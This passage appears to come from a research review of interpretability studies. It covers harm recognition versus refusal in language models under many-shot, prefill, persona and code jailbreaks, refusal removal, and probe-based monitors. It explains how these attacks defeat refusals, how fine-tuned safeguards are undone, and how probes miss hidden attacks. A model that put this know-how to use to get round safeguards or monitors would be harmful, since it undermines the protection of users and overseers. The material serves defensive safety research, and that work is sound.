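| Harmless (a cake recipe) | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| Harmful (making a bomb) | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

The bottom right cell is the most surprising. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to a harmful request should have made the answer "Certainly" more likely. Instead, the answer changed to "No", which amounts to saying that a bomb could not cause harm.

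Zhao and colleagues also summarised their work on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that "No" isn't a refusal because it answers the question, and in this task it means that the request is safe. If the refusal direction produces "No", it may not control refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional label. They think that models learn during fine-tuning to use certain words to refuse, and that the direction mostly encodes the signal to produce those words. They agreed that this may be shallower than a true refusal, and that it's worth studying whether models represent declining as a concept. Without the instruction to say "Certainly" or "No", they would expect mixed results, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining.

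The objection weakens the evidence about the refusal direction. If steering along that direction makes "No" more likely, it could also raise the model's estimate of harm without this showing in the answer. So the task doesn't establish that refusal steering leaves the judgement of harm unchanged. The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger. Steering along it makes a model refuse a plain request and say "Certainly" when asked about harm, and a general push towards negative or affirmative words wouldn't explain both.

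### When training removes refusal

If harm recognition is separate from refusal, a model that no longer refuses should still recognize harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed the harmfulness reading. The result may also apply to many-shot jailbreaking if in-context learning temporarily imitates fine-tuning, though that is only one of several theories of how it works. If so, examples of compliance in a prompt would act like examples of compliance in training, and the model should still register the harm.

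Removing refusal also had little effect on harm recognition in a larger set of models. Other developers have used the method of Arditi's group to publish "abliterated" models, whose weights can no longer produce the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared these with the original chat models and with base models that had no chat training, in four model families. Each model was scored on how well its residual stream separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The mean over all 12 models was 0.982, and removing refusal changed it by no more than 0.003. Most of these models have about a billion parameters or fewer, and the prompts were plain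 requests with no jailbreak.

The base models' high scores suggest that models learn much of the harm signal from ordinary text prediction. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, about an openly documented model, partly supports this. Directions taken from late in the original training steered the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from chat training had much stronger effects. Chat training therefore apparently does more than teach the model to refuse what it already recognizes as harmful.

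Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal to build Latent Guard, the monitor described earlier, which far outperformed Llama Guard 3 on persuasion prompts. But Latent Guard did worse when Llorente-Saguer tested both systems on plain requests. With thresholds set so that each system wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. So reading the model's internal signal may help most when the wording of a request misleads a separate classifier.

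### How other jailbreaks change the readings

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) looked for a loss of harm recognition by applying 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four open chat models. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, and took the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets as a harmfulness direction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the reading along this direction.

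The size of the drop did not correspond to how often the attack succeeded. Asking for the answer as part of a set of poems caused one of the largest drops but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A persona attack caused a fairly small drop but worked 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B. If jailbreaks worked only by hiding the harm from the model, the most effective ones should have caused the largest drops.

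Some of the apparent loss of perceived harm could be a loss of refusal, because Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at a template token after the instruction, where Zhao's group later found that hidden states reflect refusal. Ball's group knew of this problem from Arditi's work and repeated the analysis with an average over all tokens. The conclusions were similar, but the drops in perceived harm were smaller in three of the four models.

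They also found signs of a mechanism common to different jailbreaks. For each kind of jailbreak, they computed the average change it makes to the model's hidden states, then subtracted that change while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other kinds. Average success fell from 100% to below 14% in every case, whereas subtracting random changes of the same size lowered it only to 57–71%. Since the attacks varied so much in how far they reduced perceived harm, this common component is probably not just a failure to recognize harm.

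Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately, at the two tokens that Zhao's group had identified, which gives each prompt a position on a plane with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other. The persona, rewording and code attacks described earlier fell in three different regions of that plane. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and differ most between layers 20 and 28, so a researcher who looked only at layer 12 could easily conclude that harmfulness and refusal are the same thing.

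To measure harmfulness and refusal during the reply, Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over its first 32 tokens. They defined harmfulness as the difference between these averages for harmful and benign replies, and refusal as the difference between those for refusals and harmful replies. Both signals returned strongly under the persona and rewording attacks once the model was writing, though too late to stop it, and only moderately under the code attack.

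This is evidence that the model registers something harmful about its own text, but weaker evidence that it recognizes the request as harmful. The researchers built the reply-side harmfulness direction from harmful replies, so another harmful reply should score high on it whether or not the model judged the original request harmful. A model could judge a harmful request harmless and register the harm only once it appears in the reply.

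### Training the two signals together

HARC, the training method from the same study, raises both signals on harmful prompts. Let *p*_harm be the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, and *p*_ref the similarity with the refusal direction at the post-instruction token. On harmful prompts, the method penalises the model by

*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)

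where *m* is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach it. On harmless prompts the penalty is max(0, *p*_harm) + max(0, *p*_ref), which discourages both signals. The method applies the same penalties to the reply tokens. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless ones.

The more than fourfold drop in attack success mentioned earlier is an average over four jailbreaks, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless prompts accounts for a good part of it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show what the added penalties contribute:

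| Training | Mean attack success | Success of the code attack | Over-refusal on harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

The clearest gain is in over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while HARC cut them by about two thirds. Results improved least against the code attack, which fits Chua and colleagues' explanation that their method strengthens an existing harm signal and that this attack leaves almost none.

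The training is also easy to undo for someone who can change the weights, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to break it. Chua's group did not test attackers who know which directions it protects.

### When the reading of the request cannot change

These jailbreaks all change the prompt, so they can change how the model interprets the request as well as whether it refuses. A prefill attack avoids this by leaving the prompt unchanged and forcing the model's reply to begin with a short affirmative phrase, which the model then continues. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this attack in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

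A language model processes text from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Text added to the reply therefore cannot alter the hidden states of the prompt, and the harmfulness reading of the request is exactly the same with or without the attack. Because this is guaranteed by the model's design, the experiment only had to show that the reading was strong and that the model complied anyway.

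Many-shot attacks made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, but a probe still rated the requests they answered as harmful. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 3% in one Qwen2.5 model and from 98% to 5% in the other. It fell from 100% to zero in Phi-3-mini and from 63% to zero in SmolLM2. On the probe's scale of 0 to 1, the requests that the models answered under attack had average scores between 0.91 and 0.98. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 0.975 for requests answered under attack, 0.966 for requests refused without it, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The pattern extended to a model with 14 billion parameters, whose refusals fell from 100% to 15%.

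This is the clearest case of a probe still detecting harm when the model no longer refused. But Kwon took the reading at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao's group found that hidden states reflect refusal, so the probe might have been detecting refusal rather than harm. A further test makes this less likely. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, yet the probe gave these prompts an average score of 0.23. A probe that detected refusal should have scored them much higher.

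The harm signal also kept some influence. With a weaker opening phrase, the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores. When Kwon added the harmfulness direction to the first half of the reply under the full attack, refusals rose to 42%, about as high as when he added it throughout. Adding it to the second half brought back only 6%. So the forced opening seems to outweigh the harm signal early in the reply without erasing it.

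That could mean the opening phrase switches off a safety mechanism, or just that the model continues the text in front of it. To find out, Kwon blocked the early reply tokens from attending to the forced opening. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when he blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. He repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which had no safety training and so no safety mechanism to switch off. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% with the control. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave nearly the same result.

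The attack therefore works mostly through ordinary text continuation. Safety training affects what happens once the attack stops working, when the trained model tends to refuse and the base model has no similar default. This shows that text containing compliance can lead a model to comply without changing how it interprets the request. Many-shot prompts may work the same way, but this finding doesn't establish that they do.

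### What a probe may be reading

A high harmfulness score can come from features of a prompt that have little to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer found an extreme case in two prompt collections that researchers often use together, AdvBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless). AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't. A classifier that used only the final punctuation separated the two almost perfectly, so he removed the punctuation before measuring anything else.

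Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that the problem extends beyond punctuation. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on prompts from the collections used in training. On harmful prompts from other collections, accuracy fell below 45% in every case and to nearly zero in some. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did about as well as the probes on the training collections, so a classifier can score well there without using the prompts' meaning.

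They also rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by replacing the dangerous object in a "how to make" question with bread. The probes still flagged most of these. When they rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. These probes had learned the phrasing of harmful datasets, along with some alarming words. Wang and colleagues mostly probed the last token of the prompt in the final layer, so other harmfulness directions may not have this fault, but high accuracy on one pair of datasets is weak evidence that a probe detects harmfulness.

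Kwon's probe has a milder version of the problem. It gave harmful requests from AdvBench an average score of 0.97, but differently worded unsafe requests only 0.49. Training on a second source of harmful prompts made it more sensitive, but also raised the share of alarming but harmless prompts it flagged from 12% to 64%. The main comparison still holds because the answered and refused requests came from the same collection, so any effect of wording applies to both. But wording could still distort the scores of a monitor that has to handle requests from the public.

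Better comparisons can reduce the problem. In their study of roleplay jailbreaks, Chowdhury and colleagues hand-wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested format. They kept only the harmful requests that the model refused without the roleplay, since only those could show whether the roleplay reversed a refusal. A similar many-shot study could put both requests in each pair after the same examples and measure whether the gap between their readings shrinks.

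A probe that detects harm correctly may still rely on information that the model doesn't use. In one of Kwon's experiments, a direction computed from the requests that the model refused or answered predicted refusal somewhat better than chance, but adding it to the hidden states under the full attack restored no refusals.

The harm direction a researcher finds also depends on which tokens it is computed from. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the last token of the prompt and another from the highest values across all its tokens. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, yet they were about 73° apart, and removing the last-token direction hardly affected detection with the other method. So a large angle between two directions isn't enough to show that they represent different concepts. Kwon withdrew an early claim that refusal relies on a feature separate from harm,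 because the low cosine similarity behind it had come largely from over-refusal of alarming words. The 0.1 similarity that Zhao's group reported for Llama 2 deserves the same caution, and their steering results are better evidence.

### None of these studies tested many-shot prompts

The measurements in this section come from plain requests or from attacks other than many-shot jailbreaking. Zhao's group tested suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The HARC study mentions many-shot jailbreaking only as related work. Ball's group tested the closest attack, a template containing a few examples of inappropriate requests and replies. It succeeded 87–99% of the time, but it is a single prompt rather than a long series of invented chat turns. Ball and colleagues say that attacks with many examples may work quite differently, and leave them to future research.

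The prefill result is the hardest to apply to many-shot prompts, because a forced opening comes after the request and can't affect how the model processes it. Many-shot examples come before the request, so attention can carry their influence into the hidden state at the last instruction token. The harmfulness signal there may stay the same, weaken or reverse, so it has to be measured with the examples in place. Chen and colleagues did this and found that the signal drifts towards the harmless side.

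## What the model may be learning from the examples

Chen and colleagues report that harmful examples move a request's hidden state towards the harmless side. What that shift means depends on how the examples act on the model. Researchers have described the examples as evidence that the model uses, as a temporary kind of fine-tuning, and as a pattern that the model continues. All three accounts can explain why more examples produce more harmful answers, but their predictions about harm recognition differ.

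### Examples as evidence

On the Bayesian view, a language model behaves as if it were unsure what kind of text it is continuing, and each example shifts the odds. For any hypothesis about the text, Bayes' rule gives

odds after *n* examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^*n*

The prior odds are the odds before any examples. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an example is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

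As an invented example, suppose safety training has set the odds at a million to one against the hypothesis that the assistant in this conversation answers harmful requests. If each shot is twice as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, each shot doubles the odds in its favor. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by 1,048,576, so about 20 shots make them even.

| Shots | Probability, starting at a million to one against | Probability, starting at a billion to one against |
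|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 15 | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 97% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% |

The probability hardly seems to change for the first dozen shots, then rises from 3% to 97% within ten. If further safety training made the hypothesis a thousand times less likely at the start, the attacker would need only ten more shots, as the last column shows.

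Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested this idea by training small GPT-2-style models, with up to 114 million parameters, on sequences from five artificial sources, each with its own statistical patterns. The sources were equally common in training, and the priors the researchers inferred from the models' behaviour were roughly equal too.

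They then fine-tuned the models on one source only, which made the other four unlikely, and put examples from those four in the prompt. This is a small-scale version of safety training followed by a many-shot attack. A small amount of fine-tuning greatly changed the prior but not what the models had learned about each source, so examples could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the examples stopped having this effect. Preference training lowered the probability of typical sequences from every source, including the one it was meant to favour, and the Bayesian formula and its rivals all fitted worse as this training went on.

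Arora and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests and three sets of personality questions. Chat training lowered the prior for the unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the inferred probability still rose to its maximum. They conclude that chat training changes how likely a model is to start on a task, but not its knowledge of the task.

That conclusion depends on the Bayesian formula being the right one, and the evidence that it is right is modest. On seven chat models, the formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better on the small artificial models when the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the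 power law. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

### Steering and examples as two ways to shift one belief

If examples supply evidence, steering might change the prior. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the two in one formula:

log odds = *b* + *a* · *m* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

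Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of shots, and the other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, while each shot adds evidence.

Plain Bayesian updating counts every shot equally. Bigelow and colleagues add the exponent 1 − α to discount later shots, so that the formula agrees with the power laws that Anthropic found. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of shots, the attacker in the invented example above would need about 400 shots to reach even odds instead of 20.

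They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 shots, on five sets of yes/no questions about personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many shots would bring the odds to even at a given steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97. So, at least for these questions, a researcher can calculate how many examples have the same effect as a given amount of steering. The formula no longer held when steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on one other model, Phi-4-mini.

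These fits are impressive, but they provide little evidence about harm recognition. The formula treats the probability of a persona-matching answer as the model's belief in the persona, so it has no separate term for how the model classifies the question. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction would enter the formula as a change in *b*.

### What the examples are evidence about

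In a Bayesian account, the model treats the examples as evidence for hypotheses, and harmful examples fit at least two hypotheses equally well. One is that the assistant in the prompt answers harmful requests, which the model could adopt without changing its judgement of what is harmful. The other is that less counts as harmful here than usual, and adopting it would change that judgement.

More examples don't settle whether the model adopts the role of a compliant assistant, which recognises harm but answers anyway, or a looser standard of harm. Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against the compliant assistant and a hundred million to one against the looser standard, and each example is twice as probable under either as under an ordinary assistant. After 30 examples, the compliant assistant has a probability of about 99% and the looser standard about 1%. Swapping the priors swaps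 these probabilities. The model answers 99.9% of harmful requests either way, but it nearly always recognises the harm with the original priors and almost never does with the swapped ones.

Each shot multiplies the weight of both hypotheses by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at a hundred to one however many shots the attacker adds. The hypothesis that training made more plausible at the start remains more plausible, and an attack success rate can't show which one that is.

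One experiment by Bigelow and colleagues shows that the curve depends little on the hypothesis. Besides testing personas, they had a model label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, using examples that consistently gave the labels the wrong meanings. The examples give the labels new meanings within the prompt, which is closer to a new standard than to a new character. The results were similar to those for personas, and the same formula described them. Even this case is ambiguous, since a model could recognize that a sentence is positive and still write the label that matches the examples.

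Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues in which models comply with harmful requests during roleplay while acknowledging the risk in their reasoning. A model would behave like this if it had changed only its assumption about who is speaking. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking is partial, because a roleplay prompt names the character and the model has to infer one from a many-shot prompt.

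Asking the model directly whether a request is harmful may not separate the hypotheses. If the examples have established that the assistant misbehaves, the model could falsely answer "No, this is fine" as part of that misbehaviour. A changed answer would then be evidence about the character the model is playing rather than about its standard of harm.

### Do harmless examples count against the attack?

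If examples are evidence, some should be evidence in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues built this into a model with a "safe" and a "harmful" mode. For *k* examples, of which a share *r* is harmful, the log odds of the harmful mode are

log odds = log prior odds + *k* · ( *r* α − (1 − *r*) β )

where α is now the average evidence from a harmful example and β the average counter-evidence from a benign one. They subtract a further amount when harmful examples resemble each other, since near-duplicates add little new evidence. This is how their account explains why varied examples work better.

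They varied *r* while keeping the total at eight examples, and success rose with *r* on all seven models. That alone doesn't demonstrate counter-evidence, because a prompt with more benign examples also had fewer harmful ones. A fairer test compares four harmful examples alone with the same number plus four benign ones. The success rates for the text attack were:

| Model | 4 harmful | 4 harmful and 4 benign | 8 harmful |
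|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemini-3.5 | 37.6% | 30.1% | 40.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 43.5% | 35.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.5% | 38.5% | 53.1% |

The benign examples lowered the rate by 0.6 to 10.9 percentage points in all 21 combinations of model and attack type that Zhang and colleagues tested. So there is some counter-evidence, but it is usually weak, and the difference for GPT-5.4 in the table is well within the noise.

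It's also unclear what the benign examples were evidence of. Zhang and colleagues define a benign example as one whose reply is more likely in the safe mode than in the harmful mode, and give refusals as an example of safe behaviour. It wouldn't be surprising if showing a model refusals made it more likely to refuse. Harmless questions with ordinary helpful answers make a more informative test.

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) ran that test on four models with 1,404 harmful requests. Harmless and harmful examples both show an assistant that complies. If the model learned only "the assistant complies", both kinds would have the same effect, but they did not on any of the four models. Harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to answer a harmful request. By the paper's fitted formula, 32 harmless examples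 roughly halve the odds. They had no significant effect on OLMo-3.1-32B and slightly raised compliance on GPT-OSS-20B.

The simplest Bayesian account predicts the OLMo result. Any assistant answers harmless questions, whatever its standard of harm and whether or not it also answers harmful ones, so a harmless example has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should change nothing. Dai and Patel suggest that on Llama and Gemma the harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. That would work only if the model also took the questions as evidence of an ordinary chat, where such questions are more typical. But the questions would be equally good evidence that ordinary standards of harm apply, so the result doesn't favour an explanation based on persona over one based on the standard of harm.

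Training also affects what the model learns from harmless examples. An earlier version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good replies, became more likely to answer harmful requests after seeing harmless ones answered. This effect disappeared after preference training, which apparently taught the model that being helpful in general is no reason to help with something harmful. Preference training could have improved the model's recognition of harm or strengthened its tendency to refuse. Dai and Patel's measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts only whether the model refused.

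### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

The second account starts from an exact result about one block of a language model, which consists of an attention layer followed by a small neural network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that removing the examples from the prompt and changing the network's weights in a particular way gives the same output. Let *u* be the output of the attention layer at some token without the examples, *u* + *d* its output with them, and *W* the first weight matrix of the network. The smallest change to *W* that makes up for the missing examples is

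Δ*W* = (*W* *d*) *u*ᵀ / ‖*u*‖²

Multiplying it out gives (*W* + Δ*W*) *u* = *W* *u* + *W* *d* = *W* (*u* + *d*), which is what the network would have received with the examples in place. The weights don't actually change, but at that token the model behaves as if they had.

This differs from fine-tuning, which produces one set of weights for all inputs, because Δ*W* is different for every token. The formula also holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as steps of gradient descent, the procedure used in training, but they point out that any series of additive changes can be written that way. They prove that the changes match training on an actual task only for a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, where the task is to fit a straight-line relationship.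 *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), which extends the theorem, leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to many-shot jailbreaking. They argue that reading *N* harmful examples moves the hidden state *Z* of a request *x* by approximately

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(η/*N*) · Σ ∇*Z*(*x*) ∇*L*ᵢ

where *L*ᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in example *i*, ∇ stands for the rate of change as the weights vary, η is the step size, and the sum runs over all the examples. In words, take the small change in weights that would make the harmful answers in the prompt more likely, and work out how it would move the hidden state of the new request. The claim is that reading the examples moves the hidden state in the same direction.

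The paper's claim that this expansion "proves" the point is too strong. The derivation defines the new hidden state as the one that a gradient step on the harmful examples would produce, then gives a standard first-order approximation of that step's effect. It can't show that reading the examples amounts to taking the step, because it assumes this from the start. The theorem by Dherin and colleagues doesn't show this either, because the weight change it describes need not make harmful answers more likely.

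The approximation also requires a small step and hidden states that vary smoothly with the weights. A small step is a questionable assumption for an attack that turns reliable refusal into compliance. The formula also divides by *N*, which averages over the examples, so with a fixed step size, 200 similar examples would move the hidden state no further than ten would. The formula therefore explains why the attack gets stronger with more shots only if the effective step size grows with the number of shots. Chen and colleagues describe the analysis in their limitations section as an approximation that leaves out architectural details and the specifics of each model's safety training.

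It may still be true, more loosely, that many harmful examples affect a model much as a little harmful fine-tuning would. If so, the model should still largely recognize harm, as the models that Zhao's group fine-tuned did. But Chen and colleagues interpret the drift they measured as a move across the boundary between harmful and benign requests. If the examples act like harmful fine-tuning, then either the fine-tuning result doesn't carry over to the models Chen and colleagues studied, or that drift is partly a loss of refusal.

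The fine-tuning account describes a computation and the Bayesian account describes the resulting behaviour, so the two are compatible. Dherin and colleagues note that in a realistic block the exact result combines a change to the weights with an added vector, which resembles the vectors used for steering. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in belief. The same examples could therefore be described as causing a Bayesian update, changing the weights or steering the model.

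### Examples as a pattern to continue

A model could also learn to comply by continuing the pattern of the earlier replies, without inferring anything about the assistant or about harm. Anthropic analysed a toy model of this kind in an appendix to its many-shot study. The toy model's early layers gather the information in each shot at its last token. A single attention head then averages over these tokens, and the later layers combine the average with the new question to produce an answer. For the prompt "banana → yellow, grass → green, sky →", the average would carry something like "name the colour".

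The simplest case is an induction head, an attention mechanism that continues repeated text. It finds earlier occurrences of the current token and makes the token that came next more likely, regardless of what the tokens mean.

This model produces a power law for a statistical reason. The average over *n* randomly chosen shots differs from the average over all possible shots by an amount that shrinks as *n* grows. The errors in either direction cancel to a first approximation, and what remains is proportional to 1/*n*. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as

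success rate ≈ limit + constant / *n*

Anthropic's own data doesn't match this formula if it applies from the first shot. The 1/*n* term shrinks by 94% between 1 shot and 16, so the attack should be nearly at full strength by 16 shots. But on Claude 2.0, it succeeded less than 6% of the time at 16 shots in every category of harmful request, and 39–73% of the time at 205 shots, depending on the category.

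Anthropic's second mechanism fits better because it produces a gradual rise in attention to the shots over the range in which real attacks become effective. Attention heads also attend to the token that marks the start of the text, and this token's share shrinks as shots accumulate. If, for illustration, it receives 50 times as much attention as one shot, the shots' total share is 2% with one shot, 50% with 50, and 80% with 200. Anthropic did not test whether either mechanism operates in real models, leaving that to future work.

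Copying can produce compliance without changing how a model judges harm. Kwon's experiments showed this for a different attack, forced openings, which worked on a base model with no safety training. Anthropic's insult experiments, which used harmless questions, also suggest this. Dai and Patel cite a study by Halawi and colleagues that traced the influence of false or harmful examples to late stages of the model's processing and to induction heads that copy misleading text. If the same is true of many-shot prompts, the model may process the request much as usual in the earlier stages.

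Copying the form of the replies can't be the whole explanation, though. Dai and Patel began the replies in their examples with fixed strings and checked separately whether the model copied the string and whether it complied. Some models copied the string while refusing, and others complied without copying it. Harmless and harmful examples also had different effects, although a helpful answer has much the same form in both, and a model that merely continued the form should have responded to both alike.

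The averaging head in Anthropic's toy model accounts for that difference better, because it averages the information in each shot, which could include the question's topic or harmfulness. Harmless shots would move the average back towards ordinary chat. This would explain the results on Llama and Gemma without invoking a persona, and would also make the share of harmful shots matter more than their number.

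In the toy model, the later layers receive the hidden state *x* + *h*, where *x* represents the new question and *h* is the average from the examples. Since *h* doesn't depend on the question, it would shift every request's harmfulness score by the same amount. Harmful requests might then score as low as harmless ones do without examples, but harmless requests would score lower too, and the gap between them would remain. A researcher who tracked only harmful requests would see their scores fall and could wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at recognizing harm.

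## What happens to a harmful request inside the model as examples accumulate

Many-shot examples can change how the model processes the request itself, unlike a forced opening to the reply. Chen and colleagues looked for such a change by putting more and more harmful examples before the same harmful request. Their result is the most direct evidence so far on whether many-shot prompts weaken harm recognition.

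### A steady move towards the harmless side

Chen's group ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts from standard safety benchmarks, with no examples before each prompt. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most, to the models' hidden states and used the top two directions as the axes of a map. Harmful and harmless prompts fell in separate regions of this map. The group then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the fixed request and plotted the hidden state at the final token on the same map.

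With one example, the points lay in the harmful region, and the models refused. With 16, the points formed a separate cluster entirely on the harmless side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell between these two, in order. Both models showed this pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that each further example moves the request by a small, consistent amount, until it crosses the boundary between harmful and harmless that the model learned in safety training.

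The wording of the request never changes, so the examples must be what moves the final hidden state. It moves away from the harmful region, whereas it should have moved deeper into that region if it were merely absorbing the topic of the harmful text in the prompt. The examples therefore have a more specific effect than just surrounding the request with harmful text.

The claim that each example moves the hidden state by a consistent amount is less secure. If it were true, the distance from 8 examples to 16 would be eight times the distance from one to two. The order of the clusters fits equal steps, but it fits shrinking steps just as well, which would be closer to the diminishing effect in Anthropic's power law.

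### Other explanations for the move

Chen and colleagues say only that they used the "final-token hidden states" of the examples and request together, so it is unclear which token they read. The final token of a chat prompt normally belongs to the template, and Zhao's group found that hidden states there reflect refusal. If Chen and colleagues read that token, the drift may only mean that the model shifts from preparing a refusal to preparing an answer, which its replies already show. If they left out the closing template tokens, they read the last token of the instruction, and the drift would be much stronger evidence that the model stops recognizing the request as harmful.

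Even when read at the right token, a map fitted to plain harmful and harmless prompts can't separate "harmful" from "about to be refused". The direction that Arditi's group found has the same problem. The choice of layer matters too, and Chen and colleagues don't say which one they used. The directions for harmfulness and refusal are most alike near layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, so a map made there would mix the two at any token.

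PCA also adds some uncertainty because it ignores the labels and picks the directions with the most variation, which may include the length or phrasing of the prompts as well as their harmfulness. A clean separation between the two groups is weak evidence that the model is judging harm, because wording alone can produce one. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, probes scored about 0.9 or higher (0.5 is guessing) at separating harmful from harmless prompts, even at the earliest training checkpoints, when the model was close to random.

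Some of the drift could also come from the format of the examples, because the model may be preparing to write a bulleted list. For their safety tests, Chen and colleagues checked that every harmful question opened with the same three words and that every harmful answer was a list of bullet points. This reduces noise, but the final token before the reply is also where the model computes the first token of its answer. After 16 bulleted lists, a model should predict another one, however harmful it judges the request to be, and refusals rarely begin with a bullet point.

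Chen and colleagues do not report results, in the main text or the appendix, for a harmless question after the same examples or for the harmful request after harmless examples in the same format. Either comparison would show how much of the movement is specific to harmful requests.

The paper's own success rates also fit the map poorly. On the map, the request has completely crossed the boundary by 16 examples, yet with 32 examples the attack succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B at most 39.5% of the time. The mapped request may have been an unusually easy one for the attack. Otherwise, the boundary doesn't determine whether the model refuses, and it's unclear what crossing it means.

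### When a probe fails but the information survives

Chen and colleagues fitted their map to isolated prompts and then applied it to prompts full of examples. Kramár and colleagues measured how badly a similar step can fail for probes that detect cyberattack requests in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They hid harmful requests in very long prompts that were mostly computer code. The table compares a simple probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

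| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens, trained on short prompts | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts included in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The third probe detected nearly all the long attacks from the same model's hidden states, so those states contained the information even though the first two probes missed it. Someone using only the first probe might have concluded that long prompts stop Gemini from detecting harm.

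The comparison exaggerates the risk for Chen's measurement. Averaging over a prompt of up to a million tokens dilutes the score of a short request, but Chen's measurement comes from a single token, so this can't happen. Sixteen examples also take up only a few thousand tokens at the lengths Anthropic used, though length becomes a bigger worry with 256.

How well a probe works can also depend on the persona the model adopts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes an experiment in which researchers prompted a model to adopt different personas and recomputed the directions for traits such as assertiveness. The direction for a given trait varied with the persona, and this variation correlated with differences in how well probes worked. If many harmful examples lead the model to play an assistant who answers anything, a harmfulness direction fitted to the ordinary assistant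 might give a low reading because harm now lies along another direction. This is only a guess, since the study is about traits of the model's own behaviour and not the harmfulness of requests, but it is a good reason to refit the direction with the examples in place.

### Readings taken during the reply

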